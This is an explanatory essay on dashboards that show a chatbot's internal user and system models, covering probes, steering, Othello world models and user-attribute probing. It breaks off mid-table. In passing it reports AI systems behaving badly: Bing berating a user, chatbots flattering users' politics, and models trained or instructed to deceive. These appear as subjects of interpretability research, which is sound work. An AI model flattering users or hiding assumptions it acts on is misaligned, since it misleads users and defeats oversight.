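# Showing users a chatbot's model of itself and its model of them

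## What can be read inside a chatbot

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a neural network that developers train on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. The user sees only the finished reply, but anyone with access to the network can record the intermediate results of the billions of arithmetic steps that produce it. Interpretability research examines these internal computations to explain a neural network's behaviour. A dashboard would show some of the findings to ordinary users. It is a display beside the conversation that reports the chatbot's internal state in real time, sometimes with controls for changing that state.

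*The System Model and the User Model* (Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023) proposes dashboards that would show users, above all, a chatbot's model of itself and its model of them.

A chatbot's user model is what it internally represents about the user, such as age, expertise or mood. Portuguese speakers usually have to choose a gender for the person they address. In one dialogue, ChatGPT used masculine forms with a woman who wanted clothes for a formal event, then switched to feminine forms when she mentioned a dress.

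The system model is a chatbot's internal representation of its own behaviour, such as whether it is writing fiction or flattering the user. The term does not imply consciousness. A chatbot asked about a shipwreck might answer in the style of a novel or a newspaper, and knowing which would help a reader decide how far to trust the details.

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) lists what different groups could do with findings of this kind: end users can decide whether to trust or override an answer, engineers can debug a model's failures in a particular application, and policymakers and auditors can enforce rules. The groups that matter for dashboards are users, developers who debug, and people who oversee safety.

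### From a conversation to activations

To turn a conversation into numbers that a language model can process, software first splits the text into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments of them. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Colosseum", which takes up four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model from Meta. Each token then becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, which the model's layers revise one after another. The numbers at a given layer and token position are called an activation. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses LLaMa2Chat-13B, an openly available chat model whose activations each contain 5,120 numbers.

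A layer revises the vector by adding to it. In the standard design, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the rule is (leaving out a rescaling step)

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

where hₗ₋₁ is the vector arriving from the layer below, aₗ is the contribution of a component named attention, and mₗ is the contribution of a small network, the multilayer perceptron. Attention moves information between positions. For each token it scores the relevance of that token and of every earlier one, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds in a mixture of information from those positions in proportion to the weights. The multilayer perceptron treats each position separately; it transforms what is already there and often contributes factual knowledge from training. Since the layers only add, an activation at any depth equals the original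 token vector plus everything the layers have contributed so far.

Suppose a user begins by saying that her grandson installed the program for her, and three messages later asks how to reset a password. The word "password" doesn't indicate her age, but attention can bring information forward from "grandson". The activations at the end of the conversation may well contain information about her age, so they are a sensible place to look for a user model.

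After the last layer, a final step converts the vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Lincroft and colleagues point out that each run can draw only on the trained weights and the text in the prompt. So the network derives a user model, in this sense, from the conversation as it goes along, rather than from a stored file on the user.

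### Why a concept may be a direction

Researchers have had more success finding a concept such as gender in combinations of neurons' outputs, each of which is one number, than in the output of a single neuron. Individual neurons often respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts.

An activation of 5,120 numbers is a point in a space of 5,120 dimensions, much as two numbers fix a point on a map. Suppose a researcher averages the activations from many texts about men, then does the same for texts about women. The arrow from one average to the other is a direction in that space, and moving along it changes many of the numbers at once. According to the linear representation hypothesis, such directions are effective units for describing what a network represents. If so, an activation's position along the arrow roughly measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding the arrow to the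 activation pushes the model's output towards the concept. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) gives "male versus female" and "English versus French" as examples, and describes the pattern as recurring across diverse architectures.

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation for why training produces linear representations, based on a simplified mathematical model of next-token prediction. In that model, the training objective and gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce error) together favour such representations. Some of the theory's predictions also held up in LLaMA-2, a real language model.

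A layer can store far more features than it has dimensions. A space of 5,120 dimensions has room for only 5,120 directions at exact right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. The calculations in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) show that the number of features one layer can hold grows exponentially with the number of neurons, even if the next layer must be able to retrieve them linearly.

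Still, a single direction cannot describe every concept. Several groups have found the days of the week arranged in a ring. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) found that the activations form seven clusters with empty space between them, and that behaviour jumped from one day to the next as the experimenters moved an activation around the circle. Barez and colleagues conclude that the linear hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings but not a universal law. A dashboard gauge with a needle therefore suits a property that lies along a line, but would misrepresent one that does not.

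### Reading a direction with a probe

A linear probe turns this geometry into a reading. It is a small classifier, separate from the chatbot, that researchers train to predict a property from activations. They gather activations from conversations for which they already know the answer, say whether the user is under 18, and adjust a list of weights until the predictions match the known answers as closely as possible. Chen and colleagues use the form

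p = σ(x·θ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here x is the activation and θ is the list of weights, one for each number in x. The dot product x·θ multiplies each number by its weight and adds the results to give a score. The function σ converts the score into a probability between 0 and 1, and a score of zero becomes one half. Many probes also add a constant to the score. Geometrically, θ is a direction and the score measures how far x lies along it.

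With three numbers instead of 5,120, the calculation fits on a line. Let x = (2, −1, 0.5) and θ = (0.8, 0.3, −0.4). Then

x·θ = 2 × 0.8 + (−1) × 0.3 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 1.1

and σ(1.1) is about 0.75. The probe puts the chance that this user is under 18 at 75 percent. An activation of (2.3, −1.8, 0.5) would give exactly the same score, because the difference between the two lists is at right angles to θ. A probe registers movement along its own direction and nothing else.

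The probe produces the 75 percent figure. The chatbot does not compute it anywhere, so presenting it on a dashboard as the chatbot's own confidence is imprecise.

A probe can also score well for bad reasons. A complicated probe, in particular, may learn to predict the property from unrelated signals or even from noise. One check is to train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels. If it reaches 95 percent accuracy on the real labels and 60 percent on the random ones, the 35-point difference, called its selectivity, is better evidence than the 95 percent. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting such baselines and using the simplest probe that works, which is one reason linear probes are so common.

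### Moving along a direction: steering

Steering means changing a model's activations along a chosen direction while it writes, to see or control the effect on its answer. An activation vector x becomes x + N·v, where v is a vector of length one in the chosen direction and N sets the size of the change. The remaining layers then compute from the changed activations. The direction can come from a probe's weights or from the difference between two group averages.

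In the toy case, θ has a length of √(0.64 + 0.09 + 0.16), about 0.943. Dividing θ by its length gives the unit vector (0.85, 0.32, −0.42). Moving x 2.33 units in the opposite direction changes it from (2, −1, 0.5) to roughly (0.02, −1.74, 1.49). The score drops by 2.33 × 0.943, or about 2.2, from 1.1 to −1.1, and the probability falls from 0.75 to 0.25.

A step against θ lowers the score by definition, so evidence about the chatbot has to come from the text it writes afterwards rather than from that fall. If the user asks how to start saving money and the answer shifts from pocket money to pension plans, then something along that direction influences what the chatbot writes.

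Barez and colleagues treat successful steering as evidence of causal influence, but not as an explanation of how the model arrives at its answer. They warn that a direction found with one dataset or task may fail on another, and that steering can disturb several features at once or work through an unintended route.

### Decodable, used and true

Three claims about a property such as the user's age are easy to confuse: that a probe can decode it from the activations, that the model uses it, and that the model is right about it. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the philosopher Harding makes similar distinctions with a definition under which activations represent a property if they carry information about it, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the activations could be wrong about it.

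An accurate probe, with proper baselines, supports only the claim that the property can be decoded from the model's activations. That may be all an investigator needs, for instance when auditing whether activations contain sensitive information. But activations can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the disconnect between the probe and the original model as a main limitation of the method.

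*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that, in image models that count objects, the activations from which probes can read the count are not always the ones that affect the model's prediction. Probes could read the count with high accuracy at certain positions in the final layer, yet replacing those activations left the prediction unchanged. In the middle layers, replacing activations changed the prediction, although probes recovered little about the count.

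Showing that a model uses a property therefore requires an intervention, such as steering or activation patching. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate patching with a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with Paris and "The Colosseum is in" with Rome. The experimenter copies one activation from the first run into the second, at the same layer and position. If the model now places the Colosseum in Paris, that activation carried enough information to change the answer.

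Researchers can also erase a direction. In the toy case, subtracting 1.24 times θ from x brings the score to zero and the probability to one half, so the probe no longer distinguishes the two cases. If the model's answers then get worse, they depended on the erased information. Unchanged answers are harder to interpret, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested which components of a truth-detecting probe affected a model's answers. They instructed Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer factual statements deceptively with "True" or "False". They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many simpler features, and ranked the features by how closely they lined up with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The two top-100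 lists had 12 features in common. Removing 16 shared features flipped 13 percent of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27 percent. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 percent, and removing random ones flipped 1 percent.

This result comes from one model on one narrow task, and the probe's direction as a whole did influence the answers. It is grounds for caution about inferring a model's reasons from a probe's weights, but not for dismissing probes altogether.

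An accurate probe or a successful intervention doesn't show that a chatbot's model of a particular person is correct. Harding gives an invented example in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, is given the sentence "The doctor told the patient she was unwell" and names the patient as the unwell one. When "she" is changed to "he", it names the doctor. A natural explanation is that GPT-3 represents the doctor as male, though nothing in the sentence supports this. That representation could be easy to decode and could determine the answer even if the doctor is a woman.

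The same can happen to a user. Suppose a 45-year-old teacher writes to a chatbot in her pupils' slang and the dashboard shows "under 18: 75 percent". This error has two possible causes, which look the same on the dashboard. The chatbot may be treating her as a teenager, in which case its answers should suit a teenager and steering should change them. Or the probe may have misread the activations, and the chatbot has been treating her as an adult all along.

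## The argument for displaying these two models

In February 2023 Microsoft began testing a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, and some early conversations turned hostile. Pringle (2023) reported in *Microsoft's ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting 'unhinged' and argumentative, some users say* that the chatbot seemed confused about the year. The Express Tribune's *Microsoft Bing is being called an 'emotionally manipulative liar'* (2023) describes a conversation in which Bing insisted the year was still 2022 and called the user "unreasonable and stubborn". One widely reported reply included "You have not been a good user" and later "I have been a good Bing."

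Viégas and Wattenberg published their essay three months later, with this exchange as one of its main examples. They conjecture that the first line reflects a user model containing a judgement of the user, and the second a system model. They call the essay speculative and its argument "tentative and untested". They had run no user studies and had found no specific evidence of either model in any large system. The essay does not number its premises, but the argument has five steps:

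1. Neural networks contain interpretable models of parts of the world that their training data describe.
2. These models affect what the networks do.
3. Simplified readings of them would help users, as a car's gauges help a driver.
4. Conversation alone does not give users this information.
5. The user and the system matter in almost every application, so the models of these two matter most.

If all five steps hold, many chatbots should prominently display both models beside the conversation. But the steps about networks could be right while the steps about people are wrong. For example, a chatbot might have a detailed user model that shapes every answer, and displaying it might still not help anyone.

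### Do networks model their world?

The Portuguese example illustrates the first premise but doesn't support it. ChatGPT switched to feminine forms after the user mentioned a dress, as anyone would expect from the statistics of its training data. Viégas and Wattenberg concede that even a giant Markov chain, a program that picks each word from a table of what tends to follow the preceding ones, would do the same. Their guess that a "gender" feature inside ChatGPT flipped from male to female depends on networks having such features. Bing's lines are weak evidence too, because the internet is full of people defending their own conduct and attacking someone else's.

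Viégas and Wattenberg's main reason for believing the premise is that researchers who look for interpretable representations often find them. Image networks contain neurons that respond to curves, lamps or floppy ears. Probes have recovered grammatical structure from language models. A network that learned the multiplication rules of a mathematical group represented the group's elements as matrices, much as a mathematician might. Viégas and Wattenberg contrast these cases with a prediction by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that the inner workings of AI systems would be "incredibly alien".

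The cleanest case is the board game Othello, in which players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board and each move flips the opposing discs it traps. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues, including Viégas and Wattenberg, trained a small language model on 20 million games, each written as a list of moves such as C5 or D6. The training data included neither the board nor the rules. After training, the model's top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because a model trained without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, still made illegal predictions only 0.02 percent of the time.

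The team then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 percent of the time. Slightly more complex probes were wrong 1.7 percent of the time, compared with about 26 percent for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. To find out whether the model used this information, the team altered the activations until the probe's output changed for one square, then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained 0.12 errors on average, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed. Without the change to the activations, they would have contained 2.68 errors when compared with the same board. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game can produce.

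This supports the second premise as well as the first, at least for a small network with one narrow task. A model trained only to continue sequences came to represent the state of the game, and its predictions depended on that representation.

The poor result for linear probes depended on the categories they were trained to detect. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), a follow-up, reports that linear probes could read the board when trained to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player to move. Adding simple vectors was then enough to control the model's behaviour. A dashboard designer could make a similar mistake by training a probe to detect "expertise" as people define it when the chatbot classifies its users differently.

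Later experiments have strengthened the Othello result. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports up to 99 percent accuracy, across several models, in identifying positions on the board. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained each model on two variants of the game with different rules. Probes for one variant could change the model's representation of the board in the other almost as effectively as that variant's own probes, so the model represented the board the same way in both games.

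### The case for statistics, and a weaker premise

The opposing view is that language models are a "haphazard" collection of statistics. Viégas and Wattenberg call it plausible and attribute it to Bender and colleagues' 2021 paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. On this view, a model can perform well by memorising a long list of correlations, without modelling the process behind the text. If so, a dashboard would have little to display.

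The best evidence for something like this comes from *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), in which Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a network on simulated orbits until it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. They got a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. If the network had learned Newtonian mechanics in order to predict the orbits, the formula should have been Newton's law. A comparison model given the planets' masses, velocities and positions recovered the correct law every time.

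Vafa and colleagues also retrained Othello models to output the whole board. The predicted board was often wrong but allowed the same legal moves as the true one. They conclude that the models recover "enough of" the board to predict which moves are legal next.

How damaging this is depends partly on what counts as a world model. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a paper on why the planetary model failed, uses the term for a grasp of the mechanism that makes things happen. Chawla and colleagues use it for an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the current state of whatever produced the data. A dashboard needs only the second kind. It can show that a chatbot is treating someone as a teenager even if the chatbot doesn't understand why teenagers behave as they do.

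But the Othello result suggests a limit. If networks represent precisely only what helps them predict the next token, a chatbot's user model may contain just enough about the user to continue the conversation. It might not distinguish a 30-year-old from a 40-year-old if both would get the same reply. That would matter less to a user who wants to know what is shaping the answer than to one who expects an accurate description of themselves.

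Viégas and Wattenberg write that their argument does not need the strongest form of its premise. It may be enough that some functions of the activations have a general effect on the chatbot's behaviour, even if the rest of the network is inscrutable memorised statistics. A panel could still be useful if only five features out of millions were readable. They add that, in experiments with toy models, especially important features seemed easier to find as directions in activation space, though they leave open whether this holds for large models.

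The weaker premise is much easier to defend, but it lacks some of the original's appeal. If a network's behaviour depends mainly on a few interpretable models, displaying them explains most of what the chatbot does. But if the network has only scattered readable features among many statistical patterns that people can't interpret, an answer may go wrong for reasons the display doesn't show, and a user who sees normal readings could trust the answer too much.

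A user's wealth also does not follow strictly from what she types, as Othello-GPT's board does from the moves. In *From Victorian trains to chatbots, via high-dimensional geometry*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2024) frame the question as "a world model or a word model". A probe might predict that a user is rich because she owns a Rolls-Royce, or merely because the word "Rolls-Royce" appears. To tell these apart, they compared sentences such as "I have a Rolls-Royce car" with "George told me his friend has a Rolls-Royce car", using brands from Kia upwards. If the probe responds only to the words, the two sentences should get similar scores. They present the results as favouring a genuine user model. The test covers one attribute and one kind of cue, but it is the right sort of test, and the essay had nothing like it.

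### How far the gauge analogy goes

Even if a chatbot has a readable model of its user, displaying it is useful only if someone benefits from seeing it. The essay argues for this benefit by analogy with fuel gauges in cars, thermometers in ovens, and even blinking lights on coffeemakers.

In a later talk, reported in Harvard Magazine's *A Dashboard for Artificial Intelligence*, Viégas added the example of the earliest steam locomotives, which had controls for moving and stopping but nothing to measure water consumption. Locomotives exploded and people died, while engineers kept building more powerful ones. She said safety improved with the dynamometer car, a railway carriage full of instruments for measuring things such as speed and coal and water use.

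The comparison with a dynamometer car is a good argument for measuring what goes on inside chatbots, but a weaker one for showing the measurements to the public, because the car had its own specialist staff and passengers did not need to read its dials. Cars and washing machines are closer to what Viégas wants, since simple displays help people use them safely without knowing how they work. She goes further in the abstract of her 2024 talk, *AI Dashboard Design*, where she argues that interpretability can make neural networks safer and more effective only if lay users, as well as experts, have access to it.

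A fuel gauge works because drivers agree on what it measures and know what to do when it reads low. Chatbot users may not have the same understanding of a chatbot's gauges. In the interviews for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), all participants thought it was important to know how confident a chatbot was in its answer, but they had many different ideas of what "confidence" meant. They reacted strongly to imagined cases in which the indicator was wrong. Many also said that a confidence reading was not enough and asked for sources. Confidence is more familiar than most of the quantities in the essay, so a gauge labelled "sycophancy" would presumably need even more explanation.

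The essay's closest parallel is the Tesla screen, which shows the cars, lanes and pedestrians that the car's software has detected. This helps the driver judge how far to rely on the software. Tesla's engineers designed that model of the road, whereas a chatbot's models would have to emerge from training. Viégas and Wattenberg expect this difference to stop mattering in practice once researchers can read the emergent models reliably.

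Another difference seems more important. A Tesla driver can check the display by looking through the windscreen. A chatbot user can check much of the user model in a similar way, because she knows how old she is and where she lives, but she usually can't check the system model. The essay gives the example of a reading that shows whether the chatbot is writing fiction or nonfiction. This would be valuable because the text may not make it obvious, but for the same reason the user would have to trust the reading. "Nonfiction" also describes a kind of writing, not its accuracy, so the reading could be correct even when the chatbot produces a sober, newspaper-like paragraph in which every date is wrong. The warning Viégas would like to see, "I just flipped from fact to fiction", makes it easy to confuse nonfiction with accuracy.

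Viégas and Wattenberg also cite two existing products that describe their model of the user. Google's "Why This Ad" feature gives very general information on why a person is seeing an advertisement, and the music service Pandora can describe the features of songs that it predicts a listener will like. They offer these as a proof of concept, with the caveats that the information usually appears only on request and that the categories were defined by people rather than learned in training. The products show that companies can build such explanations, but the essay cites no evidence on whether the explanations help anyone.

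### Why not ask the chatbot?

A user can ask a chatbot what it assumes about her, which she can't do with a coffeemaker. Viégas and Wattenberg acknowledge this, but still see a use for a dashboard because a system may have information about its internals that it "cannot or will not express". They compare a dashboard to facial expressions and body language, which people read even though they can also talk to each other.

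Sycophancy is a better example for this step than the Bing exchange. Bing expressed its low opinion of the user in plain English, so a gauge would have added something only if it had moved before the text turned hostile. Harvard Magazine describes an experiment on sycophancy in which researchers asked a chatbot whether it preferred a smaller or a bigger government. It chose smaller when they introduced themselves as a conservative man and bigger when they introduced themselves as a liberal woman. Each reply looks reasonable on its own, and a real user, who sees only one, has no reason to suspect that someone else would get the opposite.

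The strongest evidence that asking the chatbot might have revealed its assumption comes from Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*. They prompted chatbots to score what a user was looking for on nine scales, such as "emotional support seeking" and "the user is right". The more a chatbot assumed that the user wanted emotional support, the more its reply validated the user, with an average correlation of 0.62. Probes trained on the scores also gave directions in the model's activations that could steer sycophancy, which links the stated assumptions to the model's internals. Obtaining the scores doesn't require access to activations, and Cheng and colleagues suggest displaying the scores on an adjustable dashboard.

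The link does not hold for every model. *Social Priors* (2026) repeated the test on a model and four variants with different views of AI users. The assumption about emotional support predicted validation in four of the five, with correlations between 0.15 and 0.35, but not in the variant with the antisocial picture of users, where the correlation was −0.02. A question that helps users predict one model's behavior may therefore be no help with another's.

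Asking can also change what it is meant to measure. Cheng and colleagues found that eliciting the scores could make the chatbot's next reply more sycophantic. A probe doesn't change the reply, because it only reads activations that the network computes anyway. Users also have to think to ask, and to ask again whenever the conversation moves on.

It is also unclear whether a chatbot's answer about itself reports its internal states. Some researchers hold that a model has privileged access to these states, meaning that it can get information about them that an outside observer could not reliably recover from its behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed. In one study, a model fine-tuned to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. In another, which Barez and colleagues cite, models predicted their own sampling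 temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is, no better than they predicted another model's.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined two kinds of experiment that seemed to show introspection. In the first, models predict labels derived from their own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well or better, so the task did not require access to the models' internal states. In the second, models have to detect whether someone has tampered with their activations. Four openly available models often reported tampering when they had only been given an unusual prompt. Singh and colleagues conclude that the current evidence is insufficient to show that models introspect.

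When a chatbot answers "I assume you are a student", it may be guessing afresh from the transcript, as any careful reader could. The guess may well be useful, but it does not show that the same assumption shaped the previous answer.

A chatbot can also deny an assumption that it acts on. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give answers suited to a user of one gender and to deny knowing the user's gender. Asked directly, it replied that it had no such information, while its activations contained strong signals of "female". The essay warns about almost exactly this situation, although the researchers created it deliberately. In their tests, the methods that most helped an auditor guess the secret used only the model's text. Methods that read its internals also helped, but less. Those text-based methods were much more elaborate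 than a direct question, so the experiment counts against relying on what a chatbot says when simply asked, but it doesn't show that a probe is always better.

### Are these the two most important models?

Viégas and Wattenberg "conjecture" in their essay's abstract that the user model and the system model will be the most important ones for many systems. The body gives reasons why each would be useful. A 53-year-old in London would want to know if she was getting clothing advice meant for a teenager in Cleveland, and such errors matter more when the stakes are higher, as with medical or legal questions. A readable feature related to deception would have obvious value for safety.

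None of this compares the two models with anything else a display could show. Viégas and Wattenberg come closest to a general argument in the revised version, in *Dashboards for AI* (2025), where they point out that an interface always has a system and a user. That makes the two models relevant to every interface, but in each case other information could still matter more.

Their own examples of specialised systems show this. A coding assistant may represent the programming language, the preferred style and the programmer's experience. A musician might want to see which genres a composition tool is drawing on. If someone's code keeps failing because the assistant has assumed an outdated version of a language, displaying that assumption would help them more than a gauge for their age.

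The essay lists the programmer's experience first as part of a domain-specific model and later as part of the user model, and it is evidently both. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) describes a small-scale example in chess, where a language model learned from game records to estimate the players' skill because that helps predict their next moves. Probes on this model distinguished weak players from strong ones much better than probes on an untrained network, and the estimate influenced which move the model chose.

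*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) examines what such an estimate does in Maia-2, a chess model that receives a player's rating as input and imitates a player of that strength. The study used positions where the model blundered at low ratings and played the best move at high ones. Probes for 172 chess concepts, such as threats to a piece, were about 96 percent accurate whatever the rating. Even when given a beginner's rating, the model still represented threats that it didn't act on. Retraining only the final layer raised its share of best moves in the lowest rating band from 14 to 83 percent.

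If a coding assistant behaved similarly, it might give programmers it classified as beginners worse code than it could have written. Those programmers would have good reason to want to see its estimate of their skill. The parallel is loose, since Maia-2 is designed to copy people's mistakes and a coding assistant is not. But it suggests that the most useful part of a user model may be specific to the task, rather than age and gender, which tend to come up first.

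Users themselves also prioritize other features. In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026), end users, people who build AI systems and policymakers rated the importance of 13 transparency features. All three groups rated sources and privacy information highly, and end users valued citations significantly more than the others did. In a focus group, end users asked for sources and confidence scores so that they could check an answer, and wanted to know who could see their prompts and for how long. These ratings can't settle whether the two models matter most, because people are unlikely to ask for a display of something they don't know exists. But they do put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that the two models should come first. By the essay's own account, that claim was a conjecture as of 2023, and only extensive experimentation can show which features are useful in practice.

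### Design advice

Viégas and Wattenberg recommend old-fashioned lights and gauges for the display, an approach they call "steampunk." These suit many of the features they have in mind, which are either on or off or vary along a single scale. A panel that looks like part of a machine also reminds people that they are using one, which offsets the impression, created by fluent language, that they are talking to a human companion.

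They advise against cartoon faces for the same reason. A smiling face meant to convey a single reading about the chatbot would suggest much more. A cartoon of the user would be worse, because it would have to give her a hairstyle, a skin colour and clothes that no probe has measured. They leave open whether a dashboard should use words such as "mood".

Not everyone will welcome the reminder. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) gives reasons for and against letting users see the hidden instructions that define a chatbot's role. Seeing them would let people check whether the role suits their situation, but it might also "break the illusion of interaction" or make the conversation feel less natural. That illusion is part of the appeal for some users, though Viégas and Wattenberg see it as part of the problem.

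Because there are many features and little screen space, they suggest choosing what to show according to context and drawing attention to sudden changes. In their mock-up, a panel to the left of the conversation uses an orange highlight to mark a switch from factual to more fictional writing. A feature that showed the chatbot judging the user negatively would deserve a permanent, prominent place, like a car's low-fuel warning light.

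They also want the display to show when a reading wavers. When a Tesla waits at a traffic light, the neighbouring cars on its screen sometimes flicker and jump between lanes. This is jarring, but the driver learns from it that the software's picture of the road is imperfect. Similarly, a reading that swings between "adult" and "child" could prompt a user to state her age. But a driver can see that the neighbouring cars are standing still, whereas a user can't see whether the chatbot's estimate of her age has changed. The cause of the swing may again be the probe rather than the chatbot, and the advice to highlight sudden changes doesn't distinguish between the two. Designers would need to know how much a probe's output fluctuates when nothing relevant has changed before deciding which changes should trigger an orange light.

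Some readings might be better left off the display. Inferred gender can matter for an answer, but automated guesses about it cause problems. An estimate of a programmer's skill might reassure one person and insult another. To choose what to show, Viégas and Wattenberg propose a test borrowed from a saying about speech: is it true, is it necessary, is it kind?

A true reading here is one that matches the chatbot's model of the user, even when that model is wrong about her. If the chatbot takes the teacher who writes in slang for a teenager, the reading "under 18" accurately reports the chatbot's mistake. That is the reading she most needs to see, and a designer who removed everything false about the user would remove it. Hiding a low estimate of a user's skill spares her feelings, but the chatbot can still simplify its answers because of it. Letting users choose which features to see, as the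 mock-up does, partly solves this problem, though a user can hardly choose to see an assumption she doesn't know the chatbot is making.

### What changed in 2025

The revised essay appeared in April 2025 in The Bridge, the magazine of the US National Academy of Engineering. The central argument is the same, but the tone is more confident. The revision drops the passage calling the argument "tentative and untested" and refers to the two "conjectures" as "ideas". It is slightly more cautious about the importance of the two models, however. The 2023 conclusion speculates that they will be "universally important", which the 2025 version changes to "generally important".

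A new passage addresses whether dashboards are technically feasible. It cites the weaker version of the world-model premise and work done since 2023, including the dashboard that Chen and colleagues built in the authors' own laboratory. It also mentions displays from the start-up Goodfire and the non-profit Transluce, which give users some information about the system model and some control over it. The Othello experiment, the flickering Tesla and the warning against cartoon faces are gone. Losing Othello is a pity, because it is still the clearest demonstration that a network can build a model of its world that nobody designed.

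The 2023 essay was mostly about watching a chatbot's state. The revision's other main addition is the proposal that users should also be able to change that state. It draws a comparison with the artificial horizon and the altimeter, which made aircraft easier to control as well as safer. It also suggests that adjustable dashboards may matter especially for children and other vulnerable users, and that common metrics could eventually support standards, as speedometers support speed limits.

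Viégas and Wattenberg cite *Representation Engineering*, a 2023 paper by Zou and colleagues that proposed using knowledge of a model's internal representations to steer it in desirable ways. They take its promising experiments as support for their own plan, but the support is partial. If steering along a direction in those representations changes a chatbot's behaviour, that direction is worth considering for a gauge. The experiments don't show whether a person with no training can read the gauge correctly and does better with it than without it, a question the revised essay still describes as "wide open".

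## Probing experiments: reading the user from activations

To train a probe for a user's age, researchers need conversations with users whose age they know. Chen and colleagues wanted to read age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from LLaMa2Chat-13B and found no suitable collection, so they had GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat generate one. They told the models to write a conversation between an assistant and a male user, for example, to make sure it reflected his gender, and to be creative about the topic. This produced 13,900 conversations with an average of 7.5 turns.

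Each conversation's label was the attribute named in the instruction. Age had four categories, from child (under 13) to older adult (over 64), while education and socioeconomic status had three each. Gender had two, because Chen and colleagues dropped non-binary users after noticing that the generated data confused gender identity with sexual orientation. To check the data's quality, they asked GPT-4 to guess the labels from the text. Its guesses matched the labels 88 percent of the time for age, 93 percent for gender and 95 percent for socioeconomic status, but it couldn't judge education unless the user mentioned it.

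To read a user's age, for example, the researchers appended "I think the age of this user is" after the user's last message, as if the chatbot had begun to write it. The last token of that sentence is a convenient place to probe because the next word should be an age, so attention should gather information about age from the conversation at that position. The researchers trained a separate probe for each category (child versus everyone else, and so on) at every layer, using 80 percent of the conversations, and tested it on the rest. At the best layer, accuracy was 0.98 for age, 0.94 for gender, 0.96 for education and 0.97 for socioeconomic status. A second set of probes, built for steering and trained without the appended sentence, scored slightly lower.

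Chen and colleagues took this as evidence that the chatbot has a user model. Accuracy also generally rose with depth, which suggested to them that the probes were not just picking up the raw text. That argument is weak because the appended sentence always ends in the same word, so before the first layer the activation there is identical for every conversation and a probe can only guess. Accuracy has to rise as attention brings in information from the conversation, whether that information is an estimate of the user's age or just a trace of words that hint at it.

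### What the words alone give away

A child invented by GPT-3.5 probably talks about homework and cartoons. If so, a program that merely counts words could tell the child from the pensioner, and a probe that does the same has not shown much about the chatbot. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes to read every probe score against two reference points. The floor is the score that a simple description of the input already allows. The ceiling is the best score that anyone could reach from the full input. The gap between them is the headroom, and the share of it that a probe recovers is

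U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If a probe's ceiling is 1 and its floor is 0.60, an accuracy of 0.90 is good evidence, because the probe recovers 0.30 of a possible 0.40, or 75 percent. If the floor is 0.88, the same accuracy is close to no evidence, because the probe recovers only 0.02 of a possible 0.12, or 17 percent.

The minimum baseline for the user-attribute probes is a classifier that uses only the wording of the conversations. Garg trained one on the conversations that Chen and colleagues had released, using the frequencies of words, word pairs and strings of two to four characters, without a language model. Garg then repeated the test with the user's turns alone, with only the conversations that LLaMa2Chat had written, and with a classifier trained on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested on LLaMa2Chat's.

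| Attribute | Probe (Chen and colleagues) | Wording alone | User's turns only | LLaMa2Chat's conversations only | Trained on GPT-3.5's, tested on LLaMa2Chat's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Gender | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Education | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | no data | no data |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

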